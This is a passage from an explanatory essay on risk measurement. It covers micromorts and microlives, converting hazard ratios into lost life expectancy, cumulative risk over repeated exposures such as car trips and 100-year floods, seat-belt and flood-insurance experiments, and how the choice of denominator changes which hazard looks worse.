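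The list mixes counted deaths, such as those in mining accidents, with deaths that researchers predicted from models, such as cancer deaths from very low doses of radiation. Its figures are also out of date. At the 2024 death rate, a US coal miner accumulates one micromort from accidents about every 13 hours, instead of every three. Flying has also become safer, with about 0.07 micromorts per flight worldwide for 2018 to 2022.

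### Howard's price for a small risk

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, wanted a unit of risk that people could put a price on. He explained the micromort in a 1980 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). One way to find such a price is to consider how much money you would want for swallowing a black pill that has a known probability of killing you painlessly.

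Howard built a model of how a person trades money against length of life, and applied it to a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year. For small risks, the man would need to be paid $2.43 per micromort, so he would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is 100 micromorts, for $243. Howard considered a fixed price reasonable up to about 1,000 micromorts. Beyond that, the price per micromort rises, and no sum would persuade the man to accept a risk of death above about 10 percent.

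The model also covers a white pill that removes a risk he already faces. He would pay the same $2.43 per micromort to remove a small risk. To escape certain death he could pay only $363,000, the value of all his future spending above bare survival. A person can therefore consistently refuse any sum in exchange for his life while having a limit on what he can spend to save it.

With a price per micromort, the man can decide which safety measures are worth buying. Motor vehicles exposed the average American to about 270 micromorts a year in 1966, and he would pay $656 a year to eliminate that risk. A device that eliminated it for $1,000 a year would not be worth buying. *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989) applies the method to a woman deciding whether to have a risky X-ray examination of the blood vessels in her brain, and proposes similar one-in-a-million units for outcomes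 such as blindness.

Howard wanted individuals to set their own price per micromort. In class exercises, people's answers ranged from $1 to $50. He objected to governments choosing a figure for everyone, but a county health commissioner in his audience pointed out that officials constantly have to decide how much taxpayers should spend on safety.

### From a hazard ratio to a daily charge

The statistician David Spiegelhalter devised the microlife to measure the risk from habits such as smoking. A microlife is half an hour of life expectancy, or about a millionth of an adult life. A man of 22 in Britain, for example, could expect to live another 57 years, which is almost exactly a million half-hours.

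Studies of habits usually report a hazard ratio, the death rate of people with the habit divided by the death rate of similar people without it. Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Understanding uncertainty*, an article for the magazine Plus, shows how to convert this ratio into lost life expectancy. From about 30 onwards, the yearly risk of death rises by a nearly constant percentage with each year of age. In symbols, the hazard rate at age t is roughly

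h(t) = B × e^(kt),

where B is a constant and k is about 0.09. Multiplying this rate by a hazard ratio r has the same effect as adding ln(r)/k years to a person's age, where ln is the natural logarithm. For people under about 40, the loss of life expectancy is therefore roughly

ln(r) / 0.09 = 11 × ln(r) years.

Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Using speed of ageing and “microlives”*, gives the example of eating an extra portion of red meat every day. One study found a hazard ratio of 1.13, which the formula converts to 1.3 years of lost life expectancy. A calculation from British life tables gives slightly less, around one year. A man of 35 has about 45 years left, so losing one year is equivalent to losing a forty-fifth of each day, which is 32 minutes, or about one microlife.

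His table gives these figures for men:

| Daily habit or condition | Hazard ratio | Change in life expectancy (years) | Microlives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking 15 to 24 cigarettes | 2.17 | −7.7 | −10 |
| One portion of red meat | 1.13 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Being 5 kg overweight | 1.09 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Two hours of television | 1.08 | −0.7 | −1 |
| First alcoholic drink | 0.90 | +1.1 | +1 |
| First 20 minutes of exercise | 0.81 | +2.2 | +2 |
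| Five servings of fruit and vegetables | 0.66 | +4.3 | +4 |

Smoking 20 cigarettes a day shortens life expectancy by 10 microlives, or five hours, for each day of smoking, as if the smoker were ageing 29 hours a day instead of 24. This figure depends on the denominator. Spreading the 7.7 lost years over the 45 years an average man has left gives 8 microlives a day. The 10 apparently comes from dividing by the 37 years the smoker has left.

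Losing five hours of life for 20 cigarettes works out to 15 minutes per cigarette. An earlier estimate of 11 minutes came from dividing a 6.5-year gap in life expectancy between smokers and non-smokers by about 312,000 cigarettes (16 a day from age 17 to 71). In his article for Plus, Spiegelhalter also used a long study of British doctors, in which men who gave up smoking at 40 gained nine years of life. Dividing nine years by 30 cigarettes a day for 30 years gives about 15 minutes per cigarette. If the doctors had smoked 20 a day, the same nine years would be about 21 minutes per cigarette.

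The latest estimate, by Sarah Jackson and colleagues at University College London, is 20 minutes of life lost per cigarette. Epocrates' *Smoking costs 20 minutes of life per cigarette* gives 17 minutes for men and 22 for women. A pack of 20 would take away about 13 microlives. Jackson told CNN, as quoted by Salon (2025), that smoking seems to take time from the relatively healthy middle of life rather than from the period of poor health at the end.

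### The exchange rate depends on age

A micromort takes a millionth of the life a person has left. A year contains about 526,000 minutes, so

minutes lost = micromorts × years left × 0.526.

| Years left | Minutes lost per micromort | Microlives lost per micromort |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 30 | 1 |
| 50 | 26 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 13 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.16 |

For a young adult, a micromort and a microlife are nearly interchangeable. A micromort reduces life expectancy less than a fifth as much for someone with nine years left as for someone with 50 years left.

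Suppose a woman with 50 years left goes rock climbing, which carries a risk of 3 micromorts, and her grandfather, with nine years left, has a general anaesthetic, which carries 10. If these average risks apply to them, his risk of dying from the anaesthetic is more than three times her risk of dying from the climb. But she loses 79 minutes of life expectancy and he loses 47. The order changes because she has 5.6 times as many years to lose, while his risk is only 3.3 times hers.

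Switching from micromorts to lost life expectancy can also reverse the ranking of two risks to the same person. In Wilson's list, an hour in a coal mine brings one micromort from black lung and a third of a micromort from accidents. If we assume that a fatal accident takes 40 years of life and a death from black lung takes 10, the hour shortens life expectancy by about 7 minutes through accidents and 5 through black lung.

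In 2012, the British health service's advisory body would pay up to £30,000 for a treatment that gave a patient one more healthy year, or about £1.70 per microlife. The transport department valued preventing a death at £1.6 million, or £1.60 per micromort. Spiegelhalter notes that the two prices are close, but they match only for young adults. For someone with nine years left to live, a micromort is worth about £0.27 at the health service's price, a sixth of the transport department's figure.

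### Sudden risks and habits

Micromorts suit sudden dangers that end with the activity. A motorcyclist who gets home safely faces no further risk from that ride, although the chance of a fatal crash still adds up over many rides. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, compare each micromort to a ticket in a lottery whose winner dies. The motorcyclist can throw the ticket away after surviving the ride, whereas a smoker keeps each day's tickets for all later draws.

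Micromorts can make smoking look harmless if they count only immediate risk. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* gives 0.21 micromorts for smoking a cigarette and six for getting out of bed at age 45. The second figure is presumably the average daily risk of dying from any cause at that age. Wilson's list implies about 0.7 micromorts per cigarette, perhaps because it includes more of the delayed deaths.

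A smoker's extra risk grows with age even if the number of cigarettes stays the same. The average risk of death doubles about every seven years, so if it is 6 micromorts a day at 45, it is 48 at 66. A hazard ratio of 2.17 for smoking then adds about 7 micromorts a day at 45 and 56 at 66. Microlives don't change with age in this way because they spread the whole loss of life expectancy evenly over the years of smoking.

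Expressing sudden risks in microlives can mislead in the same way as other averages of lost life. If 22-year-olds each take a risk of one micromort, on average one in a million dies, losing about 57 years of life, and the rest lose nothing.

### Denominators, averages and causes

A figure in micromorts still needs a denominator. Spiegelhalter and Pearson use distance for transport, the operation for anaesthetics, the night for hospital stays and the outing for sports. They chose outings over hours for sports because they thought that people choose whether to go on a dive or a ride, not how many hours to spend at risk. For hospitals, they divided 3,735 reported deaths from safety lapses in a year by 135,000 occupied beds and 365 days, which gives about 75 micromorts a night.

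*Estimating everyday risk* (Keage and Loetscher, 2018) includes a table that lists both coal mining and BASE jumping (parachuting from a cliff or building) at 430 micromorts, without giving a denominator for either. The figures are probably for a year of mining and a single jump. If so, somebody who jumps ten times a year takes about ten times the miner's annual risk.

The figures are also population averages. Howard's table gave his 25-year-old 100 micromorts a year from falls, but an audience member objected that about 90 percent of people who die from falls are 65 or older. If nine-tenths of the population is under 65, the average for that group is only about 11 micromorts a year. Howard agreed that people should adjust the averages to their own case, but warned that they might think themselves safer than they are, as drivers do.

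Another weakness of microlives is that most come from comparing people who have a habit with people who do not. The 4 microlives for fruit and vegetables, enough to offset eight cigarettes, come from a study that measured diet by vitamin C in the blood. People with high vitamin C levels probably differ in other ways that affect how long they live. The evidence on smoking is better because researchers could follow people who quit.

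Even the rough size of a figure can depend on the study. In January 2012, Spiegelhalter estimated that a man loses one microlife for every seven British units of alcohol, about 56 grams. That December, he estimated a loss of one microlife for the second and third drinks of the day, which together contain 20 grams.

He also worried that people would trade habits against each other, for example by exercising to make up for drinking. This may not be a serious mistake. Adding up microlives assumes that each habit affects risk independently, as multiplying hazard ratios does. In one large study, multiplying the separate hazard ratios for smoking, drinking, inactivity and poor diet gave 3.99, close to the ratio of 4.04 for people with all four habits.

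### Whether the units help people

When Spiegelhalter introduced microlives, he said that their effect on behaviour still needed testing. In *How old are you, really* (2016), he was still calling for randomised trials of different ways to present long-term risks, including time lost per cigarette.

Keage and Loetscher used micromorts to test people's intuitions about risk. They asked 284 people to place 20 activities on a line from very low to very high risk of death. Participants tended to rate the more dangerous activities higher, but they judged the relative sizes of the risks poorly. They also rated activities they had done as less risky. The results suggest that people could use help judging relative sizes, but Keage and Loetscher didn't show participants any micromort figures, so the study didn't test whether the unit helps.

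The closest thing to a test of microlives is research on cigarettes with "minutes of life lost" printed on them. *A systematic review of smoker and non-smoker perceptions* describes an experiment in Scotland by Hassan and Shiu, in which these cigarettes did more to increase people's intentions to quit than cigarettes with a warning about toxic ingredients. In *Australian School Student Perceptions of Effective Anti-tobacco Health Warnings*, teenagers singled out the same message as especially effective. Neither result shows that anyone smoked less.

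A related idea is a smoker's "lung age", the age of a healthy person whose lungs work equally well. In one trial, 14 percent of smokers who learned their lung age quit, compared with 6 percent of the others. But a smaller study cast doubt on whether lung age motivates people. Members of the public consulted for *Co-development of an evidence-based personalised smoking cessation intervention* found it hard to understand, and discouraging because it made the damage seem irreversible. Credibility has been a problem for "heart age". In a trial included in *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication*, people found high-risk results less believable than low-risk ones, and the difference was largest when the result was a heart age.

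Research on other formats may not apply to risks of a few micromorts. The experiments in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* covered risks from 0.01 to 20 percent. The smallest is 100 micromorts, ten times the risk of a general anaesthetic.

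## Risk on one occasion and risk over a lifetime

A risk of a few micromorts is easy to ignore, but people take some of these risks thousands of times. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) put the chance of a fatal accident on an American car trip at about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury at 1 in 100,000. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, so over 50 years, or 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident was roughly 1 in 100 and the chance of at least one disabling injury was roughly 1 in 3.

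### Adding up a repeated risk

The easiest way to find the chance of at least one accident is to start with the chance of none. If the risk on each occasion is p, the chance of escaping once is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping n times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For disabling injuries, p is 1/100,000 and n is 40,000, which gives 0.33.

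When the result is small, multiplying n by p gives nearly the same answer as the exact formula. For fatal accidents, 40,000 divided by 3.5 million is 1.14 percent, and the exact formula gives the same figure. For injuries, the shortcut gives 40 percent instead of 33, because np is the expected number of injuries and some drivers have more than one. A hundred such drivers would have about 40 injuries, but only about 33 of them would be hurt. The shortcut is about 5 percent too high when np is 0.1, and the error grows as np increases.

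A hazard that acts all the time has no separate occasions to count. The solution is to cut the period into very short slices. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance of escaping a slice of length dt is 1 − h(t)dt, which is practically the same as e^(−h(t)dt). Multiplying the slices together adds up the exponents, so the cumulative risk is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period (its integral).

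Suppose a new machine has a hazard rate of 4 percent a month for three months and 1 percent a month for the next nine. Its cumulative hazard over the year, H, is 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21, so its chance of failing within the year is 1 − e^(−0.21), or about 19 percent.

### The 100-year flood

A "100-year flood" is a level that a river reaches or exceeds once every 100 years on average, so it has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. *Characters matter*, a study of flood warnings, points out that the term can subtly understate the risk because it does not reflect how the probability grows over longer periods.

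| Years | Expected number of floods | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |

A buyer who stays in a house for the full 30 years of a typical American mortgage has about a 1 in 4 chance of seeing a 100-year flood. The chance passes 50 percent after 69 years. It is only 63 percent after 100 years because some centuries have two or three such floods and others have none. Over 50 years, the chances are about 60 percent for no flood, 31 percent for one, 8 percent for two and 1 percent for three or more.

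Converting the risk over a long period to the risk over a short one requires the same formula in reverse, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), where P is the risk over n years and p is the risk per year. A 26 percent risk over 30 years converts to 1 percent a year. Dividing 26 percent by 30 gives 0.87 percent, which is too low.

Expressing a risk as a long interval between harmful events may also make it seem less urgent. *Foreground:background salience* (Stone, Sieck and colleagues, 2003) cites an experiment by Weinstein, Kolb and Goldstein in which people saw this expected interval as well as the size of the risk. When the interval was long, this information made people see less need to act.

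### How the period reorders hazards

Over a lifetime, a frequent activity with a tiny risk can add up to more risk than a rare activity with a large one. The table below compares the 1970s car trip with a general anaesthetic (10 micromorts) and a BASE jump (430) for a hypothetical person who drives 800 times a year, has an anaesthetic every ten years and jumps once in a lifetime.

| | Micromorts per occasion | Occasions in 50 years | Micromorts in 50 years |
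|---|---|---|---|
| Car trip | 0.29 | 40,000 | 11,400 |
| Anaesthetic | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| BASE jump | 430 | 1 | 430 |

The car trip is by far the safest of the three on a single occasion but by far the most dangerous over 50 years. Thirty-five trips, or about 16 days of driving, carry the same risk as one anaesthetic, and just under two years of driving carries the same risk as the jump. These figures come from different countries and decades, but driving would have to be about 26 times safer to no longer be the most dangerous over 50 years.

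The reversal rule also applies here, with occasions as one denominator and lifetimes as the other. If two hazards both act continuously at constant rates, lengthening the period cannot change which is riskier. But it makes the risks look more alike, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. A 5 percent annual risk is five times as large as a 1 percent annual risk over one year, but over a century the risks are 99 percent and 63 percent.

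### When the formula fails

Slovic and his co-authors assumed that accidents strike at random and independently. If one occasion affects or predicts another, a 1 percent risk taken 30 times can add up to anything between 1 and 30 percent. Suppose a drug has a 1 percent chance of harming a person who takes it for the first time. If the harm is a matter of luck at each dose, 30 doses will harm 26 percent of people. If it depends entirely on a gene, anyone who gets through the first dose safely can go on taking the drug, and 30 doses will harm only 1 percent. By contrast, if one of 100 boxes contains a bomb, opening 30 of them carries a 30 percent risk.

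Risks also change over time. The formula can account for this by multiplying the chance of escape on each occasion instead of using the same chance n times. If the annual chance of a flood rises steadily from 1 to 2 percent over 30 years, the cumulative risk is 36 percent, compared with 26 percent if the annual chance stays at 1 percent. Slovic and colleagues mention that the US driving death rate per mile had been falling for years, yet their lifetime figures hold the risk per trip constant for half a century. If the risk per trip fell by 3 percent a year, the lifetime risk of a fatal accident would be 0.6 percent instead of 1.1, and the risk of a disabling injury would be 19 percent instead of 33.

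The largest errors can arise when a few people carry most of the risk. In each of two hypothetical towns, 1 percent of houses flood each year. In one, every house has a 1 percent chance of flooding. In the other, a tenth of the houses stand by the river and have a 10 percent chance each, while the rest are on a hill and never flood.

| Years | Houses flooded at least once, risk shared equally | Houses flooded at least once, risk concentrated |
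|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.6% |

Both towns can expect 30 floods per 100 houses over the 30 years, but in the second town the floods hit the same houses, about three times each. Applying the formula to that town's average risk would overstate the share of houses that ever flood by a factor of 2.7. The result would also be wrong for every house, since a house by the river has a 96 percent chance of flooding and a house on the hill has none. Whenever people's risks differ but stay constant and independent, using the average overstates the share of people harmed.

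Uneven risk can also look like falling risk. Among houses in the second town that have not flooded before, the chance of flooding drops from 1 percent in the first year to about 0.05 percent in the thirtieth. The chance drops because nearly all the houses that have never flooded by then are on the hill, not because any house has become safer.

The formula applies only if the same person or house stays exposed throughout. If three families own a house in turn for ten years each, the house has a 26 percent chance of a 100-year flood over those 30 years, but each family has less than a 10 percent chance. Deaths from other causes also shorten exposure. A hazard that kills 0.1 percent of people a year would kill 4.9 percent over 50 years if nothing else killed them, but about 3.1 percent if other causes killed another 2 percent each year.

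### Seat belts per trip and per lifetime

In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic and his co-authors thought this was because the risk on a single trip was too small to worry drivers. Each safe trip rewarded drivers for not wearing a belt, while those who wore one had put up with the discomfort for nothing.

They drew on an earlier experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against several hazards. The premium was always $500, slightly more than the expected loss. Only 33 percent of players insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, but 73 percent insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980. If people neglect even ruinous losses when those losses are improbable, a larger probability might get their attention.

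To test this, the researchers recruited 38 men and 41 women through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and randomly divided them into two groups. One group read the risks of death and injury per trip, and the other read the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Ten percent of the per-trip group expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more often. A law requiring belts or air bags was supported by 54 percent of the per-trip group and 78 percent of the lifetime group.

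The experiment cannot show that the numbers alone made the difference, because participants may have responded to the advice that came with them. The figures per trip came with a statement that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures with a statement that they were "quite important". Stone and colleagues later wrote that the lifetime figures produced more cautious behaviour, but the experiment measured only opinions and intentions.

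In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) went on to measure behaviour. They assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard messages saying that one driver in three would suffer a serious injury over a lifetime. The others got a message about seat belts without the lifetime odds, a message about drunk driving, or no message. A parking attendant secretly noted who was wearing a belt when they arrived and left, both that day and at a second session a month later.

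Belt use rose from 14.4 percent at the first observation to 28.5 percent at the last. But it rose in every group, and most among people who had received no message, from 5.9 to 30.3 percent. Schwalm and Slovic suspected that some participants had noticed what the attendant was doing.

People's reports of their own habits were somewhat more encouraging. The share who said they wore belts more often, minus the share who said less often, was 28 percentage points in the group with the most exposure to the lifetime odds, 15 in the other groups that received them, and −2 in the group with no message. But it was 14 among people who had watched the film about drunk driving, which did not mention seat belts.

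The script also misuses the odds by treating the expected number of injuries as a certainty. Its announcer tells three drivers that one of them is going to be injured and asks for a volunteer. If each driver has an independent 1 in 3 chance of injury, there is a 30 percent chance that none of them will be injured and a 26 percent chance that at least two will.

By January 1985, the Wall Street Journal was carrying an article by Slovic with the title *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*.

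### Flood risk over one year and many

The evidence is stronger for floods. In two studies reported in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people perceived more danger when they read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over one year. People's own experience of floods also affected how they interpreted the figures, and in a third study, photographs of houses in a flooded region raised the perceived risk.

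Six online experiments published in 2020, with nearly 10,000 participants, tested whether stating a risk over a longer period also changes people's choices. In the main flood experiment, 2,076 people each had an imaginary house and decided each year whether to pay 450 units of play money for insurance against a flood that would cost 45,000. One in every hundred participants would receive real money based on their decisions. Some read that the chance of a flood was 1 percent a year, and others that it was 26 percent over 30 years. The 30-year figure raised the share who bought insurance in the first round by 15 percentage points.

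The effect mostly lasted through 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each one whether a flood had happened. It was smaller, at about 6 points, among people from flood-prone parts of the United States. In that sample, 72 percent bought insurance even when shown the annual figure, and the effect disappeared for a round after a flood. Showing people both figures produced results in between, although the differences were too small to be certain.

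The 30-year figure did not clearly improve anyone's decision. The insurance cost exactly the expected loss, so someone who cared only about the average outcome had no reason to prefer buying it or going without. Participants were also comparing a 30-year risk with a one-year price. Thirty premiums would have cost 13,500, the same as the expected damage over 30 years. And they knew the game would last fewer than 25 rounds. It lasted 15, over which the chance of a flood was 14 percent.

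In another of the experiments, people read that the chance of a flood was 5 percent over five years, 10 percent over ten, 26 percent over 30 or 87 percent over 200. All four figures raised purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the annual figure, with no reliable difference between them. Purchases also dipped just after the fifth and tenth rounds among people who had seen the five-year and ten-year figures. Some of them apparently thought they were safe once the stated period had passed without a flood.

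A separate experiment with 2,303 people varied the probability and the period independently. A 63 percent chance of a flood increased purchases about twice as much when it covered ten years as when it covered 200. People only partly accounted for the period, because a 63 percent chance over ten years implies an annual risk of 9.5 percent, about 19 times that for the same chance over 200 years.

### Can people do the sum themselves?

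Stating the cumulative risk matters partly because most people can't work it out from the annual figure. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* gives the example of a drug with a 5 percent chance of a harmful side effect each year. Over five years the chance is about 23 percent. In one study of such problems, only one or two people in a hundred got the right answer.

People's guesses about the cumulative risk of floods seem to cluster into severe underestimates and moderate overestimates, so an average guess would hide both mistakes. The people who underestimate the risk also make riskier choices about insurance.

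In American survey data from 1995, 9 percent of women had an unintended pregnancy within a year of starting a reversible method of contraception. If every woman faced that same risk every year, 61 percent would have at least one unintended pregnancy within ten years. People underestimated this kind of accumulation in several studies, including *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1990). The 61 percent figure is probably too high, though, because some women are more fertile or use a method less consistently than others, and those at highest risk tend to become pregnant early.

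According to Ela (2017), young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once, underestimate it for repeated occasions, and overestimate the chance that they are infertile. These errors could reinforce each other. Someone who thinks that a single occasion is very risky, and then doesn't become pregnant after several, may conclude that they are infertile.

### "Every day" and "every year"

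Stating a risk over a longer period can also change how serious it seems, even when the figures are equivalent. For example, 100 deaths a day from a disease is the same rate as 36,500 a year. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, found that people judged a health hazard riskier when it was described as happening every day rather than every year, because the daily description made it seem closer and more concrete. But Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier*, compared equivalent daily and yearly death counts and found that people judged the yearly version riskier.

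Each result has a plausible explanation. "Every day" makes a hazard feel immediate, while a yearly count gives a much larger number. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the statement includes numbers and how large they are, so it would be unwise to assume that either wording always sounds more alarming.

In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) showed that a large numerator can make a smaller risk seem worse. Participants rated the riskiness of 11 causes of death, with death rates given out of either 100 or 10,000 people. They rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. A second experiment gave similar results. Format also mattered in a survey that asked people to give the risk of human extinction as odds.

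Stone and colleagues tested a related explanation, that people focus too much on the number harmed and too little on the number at risk. They asked 268 students how much they would pay for a toothpaste that cut serious gum disease from 30 in 5,000 people to 15 in 5,000. Some saw the 30 and the 15 as numerals, some as rows of asterisks, and some as slices of a pie chart that also showed everyone at risk. Students offered 21 cents more with asterisks than with numerals, a difference that could easily be chance. But they offered 61 cents less with pie charts than with asterisks, which is much stronger evidence that showing everyone at risk makes a small risk look small.

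### Is the lifetime figure more truthful?

If the assumptions hold, the risk per trip and the risk per lifetime are both correct. Slovic and his co-authors thought that motorists and safety officials were each partly right. A motorist is right that a seat belt will almost certainly make no difference on the next trip. Officials consider all of the roughly 163 billion trips made each year. At a risk of 1 in 3.5 million per trip, that means about 47,000 fatal accidents, so they are right that wider use of belts is certain to save many lives.

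One objection to the lifetime figure is that nobody decides about 40,000 trips at once. A driver who has driven for 50 years and expects to drive for five more has 4,000 trips left, with a risk of about 0.1 percent. The 1 percent lifetime risk includes the risk from past trips, which wearing a belt today cannot reduce.

This objection is correct about the size of the remaining risk, but it doesn't justify leaving the belt off. Suppose that a belt halves the risk of death, that a driver killed in an accident loses 40 years of life, and that buckling up takes five seconds. On one trip, the belt adds three minutes to the driver's life expectancy. Over 40,000 trips, it adds about 2,000 hours, and buckling up takes 56 hours. The time gained is 36 times the time spent in both cases, because taking more trips multiplies both by the same number.

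People misjudge the risk per trip when they round it down to zero. Rounding once does little harm, but a driver who does it on every trip ignores a total risk of 1 percent. The lifetime figure helps correct this mistake, but it can also mislead if the accumulated risk is shown without the accumulated cost, as when the 30-year flood risk was presented with a one-year premium.

People can't attend to every small risk, and Slovic and colleagues think it is somewhat rational to ignore most of them. A habit avoids this problem because it requires one decision and very little attention afterwards. Some of Schwalm and Slovic's messages asked people to promise themselves to always buckle up, which would make a lifetime the right period for the decision. By people's own reports, those messages worked no better than messages that didn't ask for a promise.

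Surviving a risk can also be evidence of how large it is. In a town where flood risk is concentrated in some houses, a house that has gone 30 years without flooding is probably on the hill. But a clean record is weak evidence when the event is very rare. An average driver has a 98.9 percent chance of making 40,000 trips over 50 years without a fatal accident, and a driver who is twice as dangerous has a 97.7 percent chance, so surviving that long barely distinguishes them.

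People can also abuse the choice of period, because any constant risk approaches certainty if the period is long enough. Even a 1 in 3.5 million risk per trip reaches 50 percent after about 3,000 years of driving. The most useful period is the one the decision covers. Someone choosing whether to buy a house by a river should look at the flood risk over the years they expect to live there, while an owner deciding whether to renew a one-year insurance policy should compare the premium with the risk for that year.

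## Whether one measure is the right one

A house buyer can measure flood risk over the years they expect to live in the house. But Slovic thinks that choosing a measure is partly a political act, so an analyst may not be able to find the correct measure for every decision in this way.

### Slovic's argument from values

Slovic accepts that dangers are real but denies that there is an objective amount of risk to measure. Analysts decide which deaths to count, how to weight them and what to divide by. A plain count gives the death of a rock climber who chose the danger the same weight as the death of a villager who lives below a dam and gets nothing from it. People disagree about whether that is right, and accident records cannot settle the question.

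He concludes that defining risk is "an exercise in power", because the choice of definition can change which option looks safest.

In 1984, Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope proposed defining risk for each decision by judging which harmful consequences matter and how much. When they applied this approach to six energy technologies, their ranking by risk depended on the definition.

An invented example with two power sources shows how this can happen. For the same amount of electricity, source A kills four workers and one neighbour, while source B kills one worker and three neighbours. If every death counts equally, A is worse, by five deaths to four. If a neighbour's death counts w times as much as a worker's, the scores are

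A = 4 + w and B = 1 + 3w,

so B is worse whenever w is more than 1.5. Someone who thinks that workers accept danger in return for wages could easily choose a weight that high.

Leaving out a type of harm also affects how risks rank. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide to controversies, Fischhoff notes that counting only one type of harm favours technologies that do harm in many ways. He suggests that worry could count too, since it takes up people's time and may damage their health even if no accident happens. But analysts would then have to decide whether to blame a technology for fears that would disappear if people knew the facts.

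Slovic wants the people affected to help define the risk. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, give the example of finding sites for waste plants. Of 34 solid-waste incinerators proposed in California in the 1980s, 28 were cancelled or postponed. Guidelines from a national workshop would let residents investigate a proposed plant, negotiate its terms and refuse it. Kunreuther and Slovic say these guidelines have helped several siting efforts succeed.

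Consent is a good reason to give residents this power, but it does not guarantee a good measure. The neighbours of a proposed plant would prefer deaths per million neighbours. People who live near the old plant it would replace might prefer a different measure, and they may not be at the meeting.

### Assumptions that data can reject

Barnett argues that choosing a measure of airline safety is more than a matter of taste, because each measure relies on factual assumptions. For example, deaths per kilometre is a good guide to the risk of a flight only if longer flights are more dangerous, and accident records suggest that they are barely more dangerous than shorter ones.

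In *Driver ageing does not cause higher accident rates per km*, Hakamies-Blomqvist, Raitanen and O'Neill compared 1,559 Finnish drivers aged 65 or over with 310 aged 26 to 40. Both groups had about 0.1 accidents per driver. The older drivers had 10.8 accidents per million kilometres and the younger ones 8.3, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that risk rose with age when they compared drivers who covered similar distances each year.

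In both age groups, people who drove less had more accidents per kilometre. According to *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?* (2011), one explanation is that they do most of their driving on congested city streets, where collisions are more likely.

If people who drive less have more accidents per kilometre, an age group that drives little can look dangerous even if age has no effect. Suppose that everyone who drives 5,000 km a year has 20 accidents per million kilometres, and everyone who drives 20,000 km has 8. If 80 percent of older drivers and 20 percent of younger ones drive 5,000 km, and the rest drive 20,000 km, the older drivers will have 14 accidents per million kilometres and the younger ones 8.7.

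A larger Dutch study also found that most drivers aged 75 and over were no more dangerous than younger people who drove the same distance. But these studies rely on what drivers report about themselves. Someone who drives 5,000 km and reports 2,500 will seem twice as dangerous per kilometre as they are, which could exaggerate the pattern.

The Finnish result is evidence against using accidents per kilometre to judge how ageing affects driving. That measure is also of little use to an insurer predicting an older customer's claims for the coming year, for which accidents per driver would be better.

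Testing assumptions can eliminate bad measures, but only after someone has decided what they want to know. Barnett takes the point of view of a passenger who is afraid of dying, and acknowledges that an aircraft insurer might care most about how many planes are destroyed. No data could settle whether a young person's death should count for more than an old person's, either.

### Dividing by what stays fixed

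The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* points out that people always choose between options, each with its own risks and benefits, rather than between risks. This suggests using as the denominator whatever will be the same whichever option they pick. Crouch and Wilson reasoned this way when they recommended deaths per ton to a nation that needs a certain amount of coal.

The rule works because

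total deaths = (deaths per unit) × (number of units).

If the number of units is the same for every option, the option with the fewest deaths per unit also has the fewest deaths in total.

For a traveller who has to get from Montreal to Vancouver, the fixed quantity is one trip. The distance is also nearly the same with or without stops, so the rule would allow deaths per kilometre too, even though the average rate per kilometre doesn't show the extra risk of stopping. People who follow the rule therefore still need to test their assumptions.

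For a country that needs another 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, the fixed quantity is electricity. At the rates given earlier, generating it from oil would cause about 184 deaths a year, and from gas about 28. This comparison works only if a unit from one source can replace a unit from the other. A terawatt-hour of solar power at noon does not replace one in the evening, which is why backup power was so important in the dispute over Inhaber's ranking.

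Someone choosing a career might hold working time fixed at 40 years of 2,000 hours each. At Bulloch's rates, the chance of dying in an accident over those 80,000 hours is about 3.2 percent in coal mining and 0.3 percent in the chemical industry. If the miner works 2,450 hours a year, only the years are fixed, and the miner's risk rises to about 3.9 percent. For someone who plans to retire after earning a certain sum, pay is the better denominator. Mining would then be safer only if it paid more than 11 times as much per hour as the chemical industry.

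### When the choice changes the amount

The rule fails if the supposedly fixed quantity depends on the decision. A later report by the National Academies criticises 1970s comparisons of coal and nuclear power for ignoring the option of slowing the growth in demand. Suppose a country gets 10 TWh a year from coal and insulates its buildings so that it needs only 9. This prevents about 25 deaths a year, but the death rate stays at 24.6 per TWh. Anyone who compared energy sources only by that rate would see no benefit from insulation.

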